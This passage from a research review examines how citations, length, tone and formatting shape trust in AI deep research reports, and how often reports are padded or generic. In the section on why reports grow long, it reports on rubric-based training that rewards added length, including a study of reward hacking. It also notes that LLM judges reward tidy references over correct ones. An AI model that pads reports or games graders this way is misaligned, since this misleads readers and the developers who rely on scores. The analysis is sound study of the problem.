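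These results don't prove that voters chose answers because of their citations. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and note that the number of citations may correlate with accuracy or coverage. A system that searches more widely tends to cite more pages, and its answer may win because it covers more of the topic. Voters also favoured longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind.

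### Researchers preferred citations that held up

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, built a similar platform for scientific questions and collected more than 20,000 votes. The 102 researchers who took part in its first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training before they started. For each question, the platform retrieves passages from scientific papers and gives the same passages to two AI systems, which each write an answer with citations.

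This table compares the coefficients on the two platforms. Each percentage is the chance that an answer one unit ahead wins, if the two systems are otherwise equally strong.

| Difference between the answers | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), counted together with contradicting ones |

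On SciArena, the number of citations hardly affected votes, and bad citations hurt an answer about as much as good ones helped it. These votes also look fairly consistent. A second researcher from a similar field, judging a sample of the same pairs, agreed with the first 82% of the time. On Search Arena, experts agreed with the original voter in 68% of a sample of 100 pairs, excluding ties. Some of that disagreement is natural, since only the person who asked knows exactly what they wanted.

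Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. Their work is a closer look at the same evidence and not an independent confirmation. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which measures how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. The formula for diversity is

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i, and Σ means adding up the results for all the sources. Three imaginary answers make the distinction clearer:

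| Answer | Number of citations | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Cites four papers once each | 4 | 2 |
| Cites the same four papers twice each | 8 | 2 |
| Cites eight papers once each | 8 | 3 |

A one-standard-deviation advantage in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same advantage in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The analysis controlled for the length of the answers, the age of their sources, how much content each answer had that the other lacked, and differences between AI systems, subjects and types of question.

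The drop of 3.5 points measures something different from the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found in the same votes. They didn't separate citation count from diversity, so an answer that cited more papers got credit for both. Once diversity is held constant, extra citations mostly repeat the same sources, as in the second row of the table. The result suggests that researchers dislike repeated citations. It doesn't mean that they would prefer a report with fewer sources.

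Hou and colleagues did not test whether the sources supported the claims. Their closest test used a smaller set of 169 comparisons from a project called ResearchQA, in which annotators with PhD-level training chose between cited answers. In some answers, the citation numbers in the text did not match the reference list. A one-standard-deviation increase in such mismatches lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 10.1 points. But readers can spot this fault without opening a source, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would notice a page that fails to support a claim.

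The researchers also had four language models judge the same pairs, because developers often use LLM judges when human votes are too expensive. They then damaged the reference lists to see how the judges would react. Changing the publication years or scrambling the words in the titles made the judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose an answer. Swapping the links, so that a title led to the wrong paper, made them only 2 to 4 points less likely to choose it, and the drop was significant for just two of the four judges.

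These judges could not open the links, so they had little evidence except how the reference list looked. A developer who trains a model on such judgments will reward tidy references more reliably than correct ones.

### Why the results differ

Expertise is one plausible reason why irrelevant citations helped answers on Search Arena and hurt them on SciArena. A researcher who knows the literature may recognise, without opening a cited paper, that it is about something else or found less than the answer claims. Li and Aral found that references raised trust more among people without a college degree than among graduates, and more among people who worked outside technology. This is only indirect support, because people can have a degree without knowing much about inflation or vaccines.

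Access to the sources could also matter, since the annotators in both datasets that Hou and colleagues used could look at the cited papers. Access alone can't be the explanation, though, because the references that Li and Aral showed people were also clickable, and bad links still made no detectable difference. A link helps only if the reader opens it and understands the page well enough to compare it with the claim. Researchers are better placed to make that comparison.

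The platforms also differ in how the AI systems got their sources. On Search Arena, each system did its own searching, so a long list of citations could be a sign of thorough research. On SciArena, both systems worked from the same passages, so an extra citation was not evidence of a wider search. This difference could explain much of the gap between the citation-count coefficients (0.209 on Search Arena and 0.039 on SciArena), even if voters on both sites had the same preferences.

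The reversal for bad citations is harder to explain this way. Some of it may come from the labels, because Zhao and colleagues used a different LLM judge and grouped contradicting citations with irrelevant ones. Researchers may also have rejected some answers without noticing the citations. A model that misreads a paper is likely to both cite it badly and explain it poorly, and researchers may have voted against the answer because of the explanation.

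Expertise and access most likely work together, but none of these studies separates their effects. Doing so would require an experiment in which researchers plant wrong citations in some answers, then have experts and non-experts read the same answers with and without working links.

### From short answers to full reports

Deep research reports have many more citations than the answers in these studies. Answers on Search Arena averaged about four to seven citations for most kinds of question. In the August 2025 audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, OpenAI's agent listed 18 sources per report and Google's listed 33. The effect of adding citations may level off, since five citations raised trust no more than one did in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. But on Search Arena, citation count had its largest effect for analytical questions, which are the closest to what people ask deep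 research agents. None of these studies compared a report with dozens of citations to the same report with only a handful.

Zhao and colleagues wanted to include OpenAI's and Google's deep research agents on SciArena but couldn't, because the agents had daily usage limits and no API. Votes on AI-written literature reviews are closer evidence of how people judge full reports. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes ScienceArena, a platform where experts choose between anonymous pieces of AI research work, and reports that "citation matters for literature review". This fits the results from the other platforms, but voters could be rewarding either good citations or long lists of them.

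The mixture of good and bad links that Li and Aral used is fairly realistic for a report. The councillor who asked about free buses could easily miss a few bad citations among the sound ones. Finding one might not damage the report's credibility much, since ratings in the study by Ding and colleagues did not change after participants saw an irrelevant address. But a reader relying on a whole report might react more strongly than someone rating a three-sentence answer for a small fee.

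Expertise is the factor most likely to protect readers from trusting wrong citations, but many users of deep research agents lack it. A transport economist might immediately recognise a misused study of bus fares. A councillor who requests a report because the subject is unfamiliar is in much the same position as the people who read about inflation in Li and Aral's experiment.

The experiments measured trust and willingness to share, while the platforms recorded which answer people preferred. None counted how many false claims people accepted because of a citation, which would measure overreliance directly. The two experiments took place before Google and OpenAI launched their deep research agents, and almost a third of the participants in the larger one had never used an AI search engine. People who have since used cited AI answers for two years may have become more sceptical of the links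 or stopped noticing them.

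## Do length and polished structure make a report more convincing?

Longer, more detailed text often persuades people more, particularly if they know little about the topic. In experiments with AI answers, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. Preferring longer answers can still be sensible, because they may contain more evidence. All the experiments below used short texts, so they are only indirect evidence about full deep research reports.

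### Counting arguments instead of weighing them

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, a reader thinks the arguments through and accepts the conclusion if they seem sound. On the peripheral route, the reader relies on a simple cue, such as an expert author or the number of arguments. The central route takes motivation and ability, so readers are less likely to follow it if they don't care about the outcome, are distracted, or are new to the subject. The councillor cares about bus fares but knows little about transport economics, and so may judge the report by how much evidence it seems to contain.

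*論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese-language summary, describes a 1984 experiment in which Petty and Cacioppo tested the effect of the number of arguments. Participants read either three or nine arguments, strong or weak, for a new graduation exam that would start either the next year or in ten years. When the exam was ten years away, participants responded to the number of arguments, not their quality. According to slides published by the National Cancer Institute (2020), people making little effort might simply count the items of information.

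When the exam was only a year away, the quality of the arguments mattered more. Adding strong arguments made the case more persuasive to these participants, and adding weak ones made it less persuasive.

Nine arguments contain more information than three, so this experiment doesn't separate length from content. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) kept the arguments the same and changed only the number of words. They asked 120 psychology students to list what they believed and had done about preserving the environment. A week or two later, the students read an interview with someone who was lukewarm about preservation. The long version used about twice as many words as the short one to make the same three points.

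The long version moved opinions about 1.5 points further on a 15-point scale among the students who had listed least, but only about 0.1 points further among those who had listed most. Each group had only about 40 people, and the overall test of whether knowledge changed the effect of length was not statistically significant, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Students also rated the speaker as slightly more expert after reading the long version, but they didn't rate the arguments as more valid.

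Other experiments on the number of arguments had different results. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that six arguments changed opinions more than two did, but only among people who expected to discuss the topic later. The others responded to how likeable the author was. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* compared nine arguments with three and found no significant main effect on any measure. Readers who make little effort probably use whichever cue stands out, which won't always be length.

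Long reports also tend to repeat their findings, for example in the summary, the body and a table. Repeated statements seem more valid than new ones, presumably because they feel familiar, an effect psychologists call the illusion of truth. In *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*, Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques studied how this effect influences persuasion by showing people the same arguments once or twice. A reader who sees the Eastmere figure three times may feel surer of it, even though all three mentions come from one press release.

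### Longer explanations for the same answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether length makes AI answers more convincing. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

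The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. In their hypothetical example, the model's confidence in a wrong answer is 46%, while a person who reads the explanation puts it at 95%.

To measure how far confidence strays from accuracy, they sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

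ECE = Σ (n / N) × |confidence − accuracy|

Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. Suppose a reader gives 20 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 12 of them (60%) are right. The reader gives another 20 answers a 70% chance, and 10 of them (50%) are right. The groups are off by 30 and 20 percentage points, so the error is 25 points, or 0.25.

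In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people's estimates of how likely the model was to be right had an error of about 0.29, whether or not they thought they knew the subject. The models' own confidence had a much lower error, and Steyvers and colleagues call the difference the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, the gap arose mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

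The error was this large partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. The same high ratings would have been closer to the truth on easier questions or with a better model.

A second measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgment would give 1. This measure depends less directly than the first on how often the model is right.

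| Model that wrote the answers | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had information about which of their answers were shaky, and their explanations mostly failed to pass it on.

In a second set of experiments, with 179 people, the researchers kept the answers the same but varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model supposedly was. People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The data comparing long and short explanations were 25 times more likely if length affected confidence than if it didn't.

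The extra words didn't help people judge the answers. On the 0.5-to-1 measure, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare answers, and the statistics moderately favoured there being no real difference. Both scores may be low partly because the researchers varied how sure the model sounded without regard to how sure it was. (The effect of matching the two belongs with the designs for marking uncertainty.)

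This is the clearest evidence that people can trust longer answers more than they should, because the answers were equally accurate at every length. However, the participants had little knowledge of their own to draw on. When those in the multiple-choice experiments chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Length may also influence specialists. Steyvers and colleagues cite experiments by Goldberg and colleagues on academic peer review, in which longer reviews seemed more persuasive and informative even when they contained the same information.

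### Detail persuades, and so does a neutral tone

Besides being long, reports supply statistics, facts and sources, usually in an even tone. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail and tone of AI responses in an experiment with 304 US adults. Participants used a slider to rate how strongly they believed a factual claim or agreed with an opinion, before and after reading an AI response.

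A low-detail response had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic. A high-detail response had at least two of each. The tone of each response was also hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral, or assertive ("undoubtedly").

High detail more than doubled the odds that someone would switch sides. For example, if 30% of people would switch after a low-detail response, about 50% would switch after a high-detail one. High detail also moved the slider an estimated 3.7 points further towards the AI's position. Both estimates are for hedged responses, the baseline in the analysis, but the researchers found no significant evidence that the effect of detail depended on tone. The paper gives the same average movement, 11.6 points, for both levels of detail, but one of these must be a misprint, because the averages for the three tones imply an overall average of about 13.

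The neutral tone was the most persuasive. It moved beliefs 5.8 points further than hedging did, while the assertive tone moved them 3.4 points further. Only the neutral tone made people significantly more likely to switch sides than hedging did. The model used this tone by default, leaving out words such as "might" and "possibly". An agent that writes everything this way states even its weak claims in the most persuasive of the three tones.

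The experiment can't show that detail causes overreliance, because the AI's answers to the factual questions were always correct. Participants who followed them became more accurate, and the share of correct judgments rose from 63% to 80%. The researchers also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of these questions right, which removed some of the people the AI had persuaded least.

The results on opinion questions are more worrying. The AI was equally likely to argue for or against each participant's view, and agreement with the AI rose from 50% to 65%. But "detail" here means citations, facts and statistics together, and a sensible reader should give those some weight. The results don't show which of them persuaded people, or whether longer text without them would have worked as well.

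### Shorter, smoother and more credible

Readers can also find a text more credible after it has lost detail. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 AI rewrites. At each step, a fresh copy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash received the previous version, with an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. People then read either the original or the final version. Readers of the final version rated it as more credible and polished, but they remembered fewer facts correctly and found it less balanced.

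One of the texts was a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details in it, and about nine survived on average. Place names and sums of money tended to last, while half of the percentages, quotations and hedges disappeared within one to three rewrites. The final versions were about 50 words long.

The rewritten text had lost most of its length and detail, so neither can explain why it would seem more credible. That leaves the wording, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of polish, because the rewriting that smoothed the prose also removed hedges, attributions and competing views, any of which might have given readers a reason for doubt.

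Tone may help reconcile this with the experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which a neutral tone persuaded people most. Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 rewrites, all ten had moved close to 4.4 on a 10-point scale of assertiveness. That moderately confident tone is roughly similar to the neutral one, although the two studies measured tone differently.

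Rewriting also added structure. A balanced text about data privacy began with three perspectives, no lists, and a clear statement that every option had trade-offs. On average, the final versions kept fewer than one of the three perspectives and had about one numbered or bulleted list. Only 59% still mentioned the trade-offs. The final versions looked more like organised briefings but contained less information about where people disagreed.

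Some deep research systems, including those that Hirsch and colleagues examined, pass material through several agents in turn. That is far fewer than 100 rewrites, but the earliest rewrites caused much of the damage to the library article, and a typical hedge had a half-life of one rewrite. A final report could therefore lose many of its sources' qualifications after only a few steps. The instruction to pass on only the important parts encouraged some of this loss, so an agent told to preserve caveats might do better.

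### Why people vote for longer answers

People comparing two answers also favour the longer one. Zhao and colleagues compared length coefficients from four voting platforms, estimated with the same kind of Bradley–Terry analysis as the citation coefficients. The last column again gives the chance that an answer one unit ahead in length wins.

| Platform | What people compare | Length coefficient | Chance of winning |
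|---|---|---|---|
| Search Arena | Answers with web search | 0.33 | 58% |
| Vision Arena | Answers about images | 0.27 | 57% |
| Chatbot Arena | General chatbot answers | 0.25 | 56% |
| SciArena | Cited answers to scientific questions | 0.141 | 54% |

Length mattered less to the researchers on SciArena than to the general public on the other sites, but it still mattered. On SciArena, the coefficient for length was more than three times the coefficient for the number of citations, and close to the coefficient for citations that supported their claims. The comparison between platforms is rough, because the questions and AI systems differed as well as the voters.

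Hou and colleagues found that length had a large effect on choices in one of their two expert datasets and no significant effect in the other. Expertise alone doesn't seem to determine how much people reward length.

Zhao and colleagues treat a lower length coefficient as a sign of more reliable votes. That is reasonable if length has no value in itself, but a longer answer may cover a point the shorter one missed. They found that answers that had lost, or that voters had judged poor, often lacked detail, giving the main points without the mechanisms, examples or numbers. The winning answers from OpenAI's o3, then the top model, tended to explain the cited papers more fully and cover more of the question.

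They also asked four researchers to spend an hour with each of several research tools in May 2025, including OpenAI's and Google's deep research agents. For exploratory questions, the longer deep research reports sometimes contained more useful information than SciArena's answers. The sample is tiny, but little of the other evidence here concerns full reports.

A length coefficient can't show whether voters wanted the extra content or merely took length as a sign of quality. One way to find out is to hold the content constant, as Wood and colleagues did with their wordier arguments. Steyvers and colleagues came close by holding the answers constant. Length still had an effect in both studies, which suggests that at least part of the preference is a bias.

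### What LLM judges reward

LLM judges also have biases. Saito and colleagues (2023), whom Steyvers and colleagues cite, studied "verbosity bias", a preference for longer answers, in language models that produce preference data.

A judge that can't open links can also miss false references, as happened with most of the swapped links in the study by Hou and colleagues. Such a judge may give a report credit for an invented source if its title and date are plausible.

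LLM judges are also poor substitutes for experts on this kind of work. Zhao and colleagues gave language models 2,000 pairs of scientific answers that a researcher had already voted on. The best judge, o3, agreed with the researcher 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 82% for a second researcher. The newest models may do better.

These weaknesses matter most when a judge scores a whole report or picks the better of two. If the judge rewards length and tidy references, a developer can raise the score without making the report more accurate. The citation audits are less prone to this because their judges compare one claim at a time with the source's text. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that human choices carry a similar risk, because people prefer detailed explanations and models trained on those choices may learn to write overly convincing ones.

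### Headings, tables and layout

Very little evidence isolates the effect of headings, tables or page layout on trust. Zhao and colleagues removed such formatting from answers on SciArena because earlier research had found that bold text, bullet points and emojis could sway votes. They told the models to write plain text and used another model to remove any formatting that remained. The SciArena votes therefore can't show whether layout matters, but they do show that researchers favoured longer answers even without formatting.

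The other experiments don't isolate the effect of polished structure. Steyvers and colleagues varied length and stated confidence, and Wu and colleagues varied detail and tone. In the rewriting study, lists appeared as hedges and perspectives disappeared, so how much the lists contributed is unknown. Perplexity's *DRACO* benchmark scored its top system higher for presentation than for accuracy. This shows that a report can look better than it is, but it doesn't show how readers respond.

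Researchers could test the effect of formatting directly by giving two groups of readers the same report with the same planted errors. One group would get a version with headings, a summary and tables, and the other would get plain paragraphs. Readers might trust the formatted version more than it deserves, but the formatting might also help them find the errors, since tables put figures side by side and headings make a doubtful claim easier to locate.

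## Are the reports padded or generic?

Deep research reports are long, and some of that length is repetition or filler. Agents also often fail to judge which points matter most and develop them properly, and this fault is better documented than the padding. The evidence on quality below comes from full reports, but language models did nearly all the grading. Some of the evidence on why models write at length comes from shorter answers.

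### Four complaints that people run together

One early user found the first reports dense and insightful, then got used to their phrasing and decided that they read like any other AI text, with little in them for their length. That complaint could mean several things. The councillor's report on free buses might:

- repeat itself, by giving the same Eastmere figure three times
- stray from the question, with a page on the history of ticket machines
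- state the obvious, for example that free buses have both costs and benefits
- lack judgement about what matters, by giving the design of new bus passes as much space as the lost fare income.

An editor could fix repetition and digressions by deleting text, but replacing a platitude requires more research, and deciding what deserves space requires some understanding of the choice the town faces.

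Users have made all four complaints. In a comment on John Q's Crooked Timber blog post *Is Deep Research deep?* (2025), Alex SL described a report, from a research tool other than OpenAI's, in which five of the nine references covered a tiny part of the topic. Alex SL compared this to a student asked to survey Chinese history since the Han dynasty who spends more than half the time on a single battle. A video game engineer thought most of the agents' insights about that field were wrong and no deeper than small talk at a party. Another user, comparing the pay of village managers around Chicago, found useful new sources but thought the agent had done about 60% of the work and presented it as the whole job.

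These are individual impressions, mostly of early products. Researchers have since tried to measure some of the same faults.

### How long the reports are

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, gave three commercial agents 101 research requests and counted the words in their reports.

| Agent | Mean words | Median | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 7,519 | 7,562 | 2,909 | 14,640 |
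| ChatGPT | 6,270 | 5,481 | 1,328 | 18,824 |
| Perplexity | 1,829 | 1,579 | 128 | 7,352 |

Gemini's average report takes half an hour to read at 250 words a minute, and Perplexity's takes about seven minutes. The requests were fairly demanding, averaging 88 words each, so a long answer was sometimes reasonable.

### Repetition

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) attributes repetition to agents that rely on a few sources and reuse them in several sections with slightly different wording. A judge that reads a whole report at once often misses this, so the researchers had GPT-4o compare two paragraphs at a time and score each pair from 0 (almost everything repeated) to 4 (almost nothing repeated). In one example used to guide the judge, a pair scores 3 (slight repetition) because both paragraphs mention the Boston Marathon, but one is about physical endurance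 and the other about mental resilience.

The report's redundancy score is the average over all the pairs compared:

Redundancy score = (1 / n) × Σ pair score

where n is the number of pairs. Despite its name, a higher score means less redundancy. The table gives the results for 100 reports from each agent in August and September 2025, with two of the study's quality scores, also out of 4. Length is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

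| Agent | Mean length (tokens) | Redundancy score | Comprehensiveness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.15 | 3.65 | 2.93 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.52 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.71 | 3.16 | 3.07 |

All four averages fall between "slight repetition" and "almost no repetition", but averaging over pairs of paragraphs can hide a lot of repetition, especially in a long report. Suppose the second half of a 58-paragraph report repeats the first half word for word. Only 29 of the 1,653 possible pairs are duplicates. If those 29 score 0 and the rest score 4, the report averages 3.93, better than any of the agents, although half of it is redundant. An eight-paragraph report with the same fault would average 3.43.

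The measure therefore favors long reports, which makes Gemini's last place stronger evidence of repetition. Fan and colleagues also compared at most 30 pairs per report, so they could easily have missed a few badly repetitive passages. They left out the first and last paragraphs because introductions and conclusions can reasonably repeat the body, but some readers may mean that kind of repetition when they call a report padded.

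The judge's redundancy scores differed from those of human experts by an average of 0.31 points, even after the researchers had adjusted its instructions to match the experts' scores on the same reports. The 0.02-point gap between OpenAI and Qwen is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the gap between Gemini and the others is probably real.

### Filler and digressions

People in an earlier user study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked for less "fluff", so the researchers' August 2025 audit measured the share of a report's statements that were relevant to the question. OpenAI's agent scored 87.5%, You.com's 45.5%, Perplexity's 22.5%, Microsoft's 13.2% and Google's 12.4%. Taken literally, Google's score means that about seven out of eight statements in Gemini's reports were filler. The quick answers from ordinary AI search engines scored between 76% and 85%.

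That is hard to believe, given how the judge assigned the label. The judge was told to count a sentence as relevant if it contained anything related to the answer, and to almost always count sentences with a citation. The only exceptions were introductions, conclusions and similar sentences with no information in them. By that rule, about 21 of the 24 statements in an average Gemini report would have to contain no information.

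The figure of 24 statements for Gemini is odd. If Gemini's reports were as long as those Sharma and colleagues collected, each statement would contain more than 300 words, compared with about 44 for OpenAI. The studies' different questions can't explain so large a gap, and Fan and colleagues found that Gemini wrote the longest reports in the same weeks. The audit's software may have captured only part of each Gemini report.

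OpenAI's high relevance score of 87.5% is doubtful too. Its shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, as do those of GPT-5 with ordinary web search (41.1% and 58.9%) and You.com's ARI agent (37.15% and 62.85%). One figure may have come from subtracting the other from 100%, in which case OpenAI's 87.5% could be the share of statements with support rather than the share that were relevant.

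Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on confidence and factual support, but they report no such check for relevance. Neither the 87.5% nor the 12.4% is good evidence about padding. Even a sound measure of relevance would mostly catch empty sentences and miss loosely related material, because a judge could easily decide that a page on ticket machines was related to a question about bus fares.

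### Missing judgement

In the study by Sharma and colleagues, experts wrote between 20 and 43 criteria for each request. Some covered what the request explicitly asked for. Others covered implicit requirements, which a well-informed person would expect without asking, such as side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. A third kind covered synthesis, or drawing conclusions from several sources instead of listing what each one found.

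Implicit requirements and synthesis together accounted for 45% to 50% of the criteria that agents failed, partly because so many of the criteria tested implicit requirements. Most failures on implicit requirements were on optional criteria, which separate an excellent report from an adequate one. Clarity, organisation and tone caused far fewer failures. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sorted failures into 14 categories and similarly found that agents had less trouble understanding instructions than finding evidence, combining it and reasoning soundly from it.

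*DEER* tested reports on 50 expert-level tasks, giving the LLM judge a list of what specialists would expect in each report. In *DEER*'s updated results, presented at a 2026 conference under the heading "A Long, Cited Report Is Not Necessarily a Good Report", OpenAI's agent scored 7.5 out of 10 for format and style but 4.8 for fulfilling the request. The more detailed scores suggest why. Reports scored 4.8 for including and explaining the required elements, but only 2.3 for developing the major ones sufficiently. A report that mentions nearly everything but develops little of it will seem generic even if nothing in it is repeated or irrelevant. Reports also scored 3.8 for scope, which covers whether they make clear what they include, leave out and assume.

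Searching the web seems to make this harder. *DEER* compared deep research agents with reasoning models that wrote their reports without any search.

| Model family | Fulfils the request: no search | Fulfils the request: deep research | Sound analysis: no search | Sound analysis: deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.54 | 4.79 | 6.21 | 5.33 |
| Claude | 5.08 | 4.51 | 5.70 | 5.31 |
| Gemini | 4.96 | 4.66 | 5.74 | 5.56 |
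| Qwen | 5.03 | 4.22 | 5.32 | 4.80 |

*DEER* suggests that material from many sources can blur the question and the line of argument. GPT-5.2 gave these scores and may have favoured reports by its own model family, but the pattern is the same in all four families. The tasks may also have contributed, since experts adapted them from difficult exam questions that reward reasoning. A question about free buses depends more on facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. The models without search also did far worse on the accuracy and sourcing of their information, where OpenAI's scored 2.1 and its deep research agent scored 7.0.

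More recent agents still vary a great deal in how well they use their material. *CompareDR* tested nine systems in autumn 2026. ChatGPT's agent scored 93 out of 100 for meeting the request's requirements, and Gemini's scored 81. For synthesis, they scored 74 and 28, and for readability, which includes how efficiently someone can read the report, 72 and 33. The judge scored synthesis and readability by comparing each report with its rivals, so the average is about 50 however good the reports are, and the lower numbers don't show that reports in general are badly synthesised or hard to read. They do show that two agents can both cover most of what a request asks for and still differ greatly in how well they synthesise and present the material.

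None of these studies measures obvious generalities separately. *TVIR* (2026), a benchmark for illustrated reports, comes closest. Its grading scale penalizes generic phrases and "throat-clearing", but combines them with repetition in a single conciseness score. A general measure may not be possible, because what is obvious depends on the reader. A transport economist would skip an explanation of how free fares cost money through lost revenue and extra buses, but the councillor might need it.

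### Why the reports grow long

Developers often grade reports with a rubric, a list of things a good report should contain. Sharma and colleagues calculate the score as

S = Σ (w × m) / Σ (positive w)

where w is the weight of a criterion and m is 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 if it doesn't. Faults have negative weights.

Suppose the rubric for the councillor's question gives 5 points for passenger numbers, 5 for costs and 3 for the effect on traffic, and deducts 2 for an irrelevant digression. A report that covers only passengers and costs scores 10/13, or 77%. Adding a section on traffic raises the score to 100%. If the agent also adds its page on ticket machines, the score drops to 11/13, or 85%, which is still higher than the shorter report's score. Repeating the Eastmere figure doesn't lower the score, because no criterion penalizes repetition.

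Some developers use such scores to train agents as well as to test them. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes how a model can learn by trial and error to write answers that an LLM judge scores highly on a rubric. The reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is

R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

An extra paragraph that satisfies a tenth of the rubric by weight raises the reward by 0.05. The formula has no term for brevity, so extra length lowers the reward only if it reduces one of the other scores.

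*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during this kind of training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length was essentially unrelated to meeting criteria that required something to be absent. The analysis is correlational, and the answers were much shorter than deep research reports. Still, the pattern is consistent with how the scoring works, and longer answers carry more risk of error because each additional claim could be wrong.

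Benchmarks for full reports can also favour expansion. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) forced an agent to expand its report between 0 and 15 times, and the agent's benchmark score rose until about the ninth expansion, then levelled off. The *ReportLogic* (2026) benchmark rejects "inherently short" questions that can't fill a report with several sections. That makes sense for a test of long reports, but it means the test can't reward an agent for recognising that two paragraphs would be enough.

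People and automated graders often favour longer answers, which adds to the pressure to write long reports. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) compared reports of similar length to counter this bias. But graders don't always prefer the longest report. In the study by Fan and colleagues, Gemini's reports were the longest and scored lowest for overall quality. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the judge was biased against very long text.

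Rewarding accuracy alone is a poor solution, because a model can avoid errors by writing very little. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), training a small model only to make well-grounded claims raised its grounding score from 0.21 to 0.41 but lowered its coverage of what the answer should contain from 0.46 to 0.33. The same reward made another model's answers sharply shorter early in training. Developers therefore have a good reason to reward coverage too.

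Even a perfectly trained agent usually wouldn't know what the reader already knows. If it can't tell whether the councillor understands how towns pay for buses, it is safer to include the explanation. Clarifying questions might help. Fan and colleagues found that Qwen's agent tended to write better reports when it asked better questions before starting, although they don't say how strong the correlation was.

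### What the extra length is worth

Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports by the same agent tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.28 for Gemini and ChatGPT. Even at 0.28, length would account for only about 8% of the variation in scores. The researchers attribute the link mainly to longer reports containing more information, since each criterion checks for specific content rather than a general impression of quality. But they concede that judges could favour length even on specific criteria, and that settling the question would require an experiment that varies length while keeping the information the same.

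Comparing the agents suggests that extra words bring diminishing returns. Perplexity's reports had 24% as many words as Gemini's but scored 84% as high (56.6% compared with 67.7%). The agents differ in other ways, so length may not explain the gap.

*DRBench Pro* (2026) had the same models repeat 24 research tasks with a target of 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank by almost half, from an average of 2,252 words to 1,198, and its score for covering the relevant knowledge fell by about an eighth, from 49.1% to 43.3%. The text that was lost was not necessarily padding, because the easiest points to cover probably take the fewest words, and the points that disappear may be those a specialist needs most.

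Some users care less about the narrative than about the material the agent finds. John Q, who was drafting a book on falling birth rates, asked OpenAI's agent whether theorists of population change had expected numbers to stabilise eventually. The answer was mostly "yes", but the agent gave it at some length, with references ready for bibliographic software. John Q thinks this saves a lot of time as long as the user checks the references, because the agent finds strands of research and United Nations reports that a Google Scholar search might miss. A reader who uses a report this way loses little by skipping its generalities, unlike the councillor, who wants a recommendation to take to a meeting.

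One answer is to let readers choose the length. *MIRA* (2026), an agent that writes illustrated reports, has concise and detailed modes, which also determine how much research it does. In an example chosen by its developers, the request named eight concepts. The concise report mentioned seven in 10 sentences, while the detailed report mentioned all eight in 59. The concise report didn't mention the studies of the material's microscopic structure that the detailed one described.

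## How often do readers check the sources?

Readers rarely open the sources that AI systems cite. In the logs of a tool that writes long, cited reports for researchers, about one report in twenty led to a click on a cited paper. On Google's search pages, people clicked a source in an AI summary on about one visit in a hundred. Neither figure comes from a deep research agent, because OpenAI, Google and Perplexity don't seem to have published click rates for theirs. Clicks also miss some of the checking people do. An experiment that recorded every web page its participants visited found far more checking.

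### Clicks in long, cited reports

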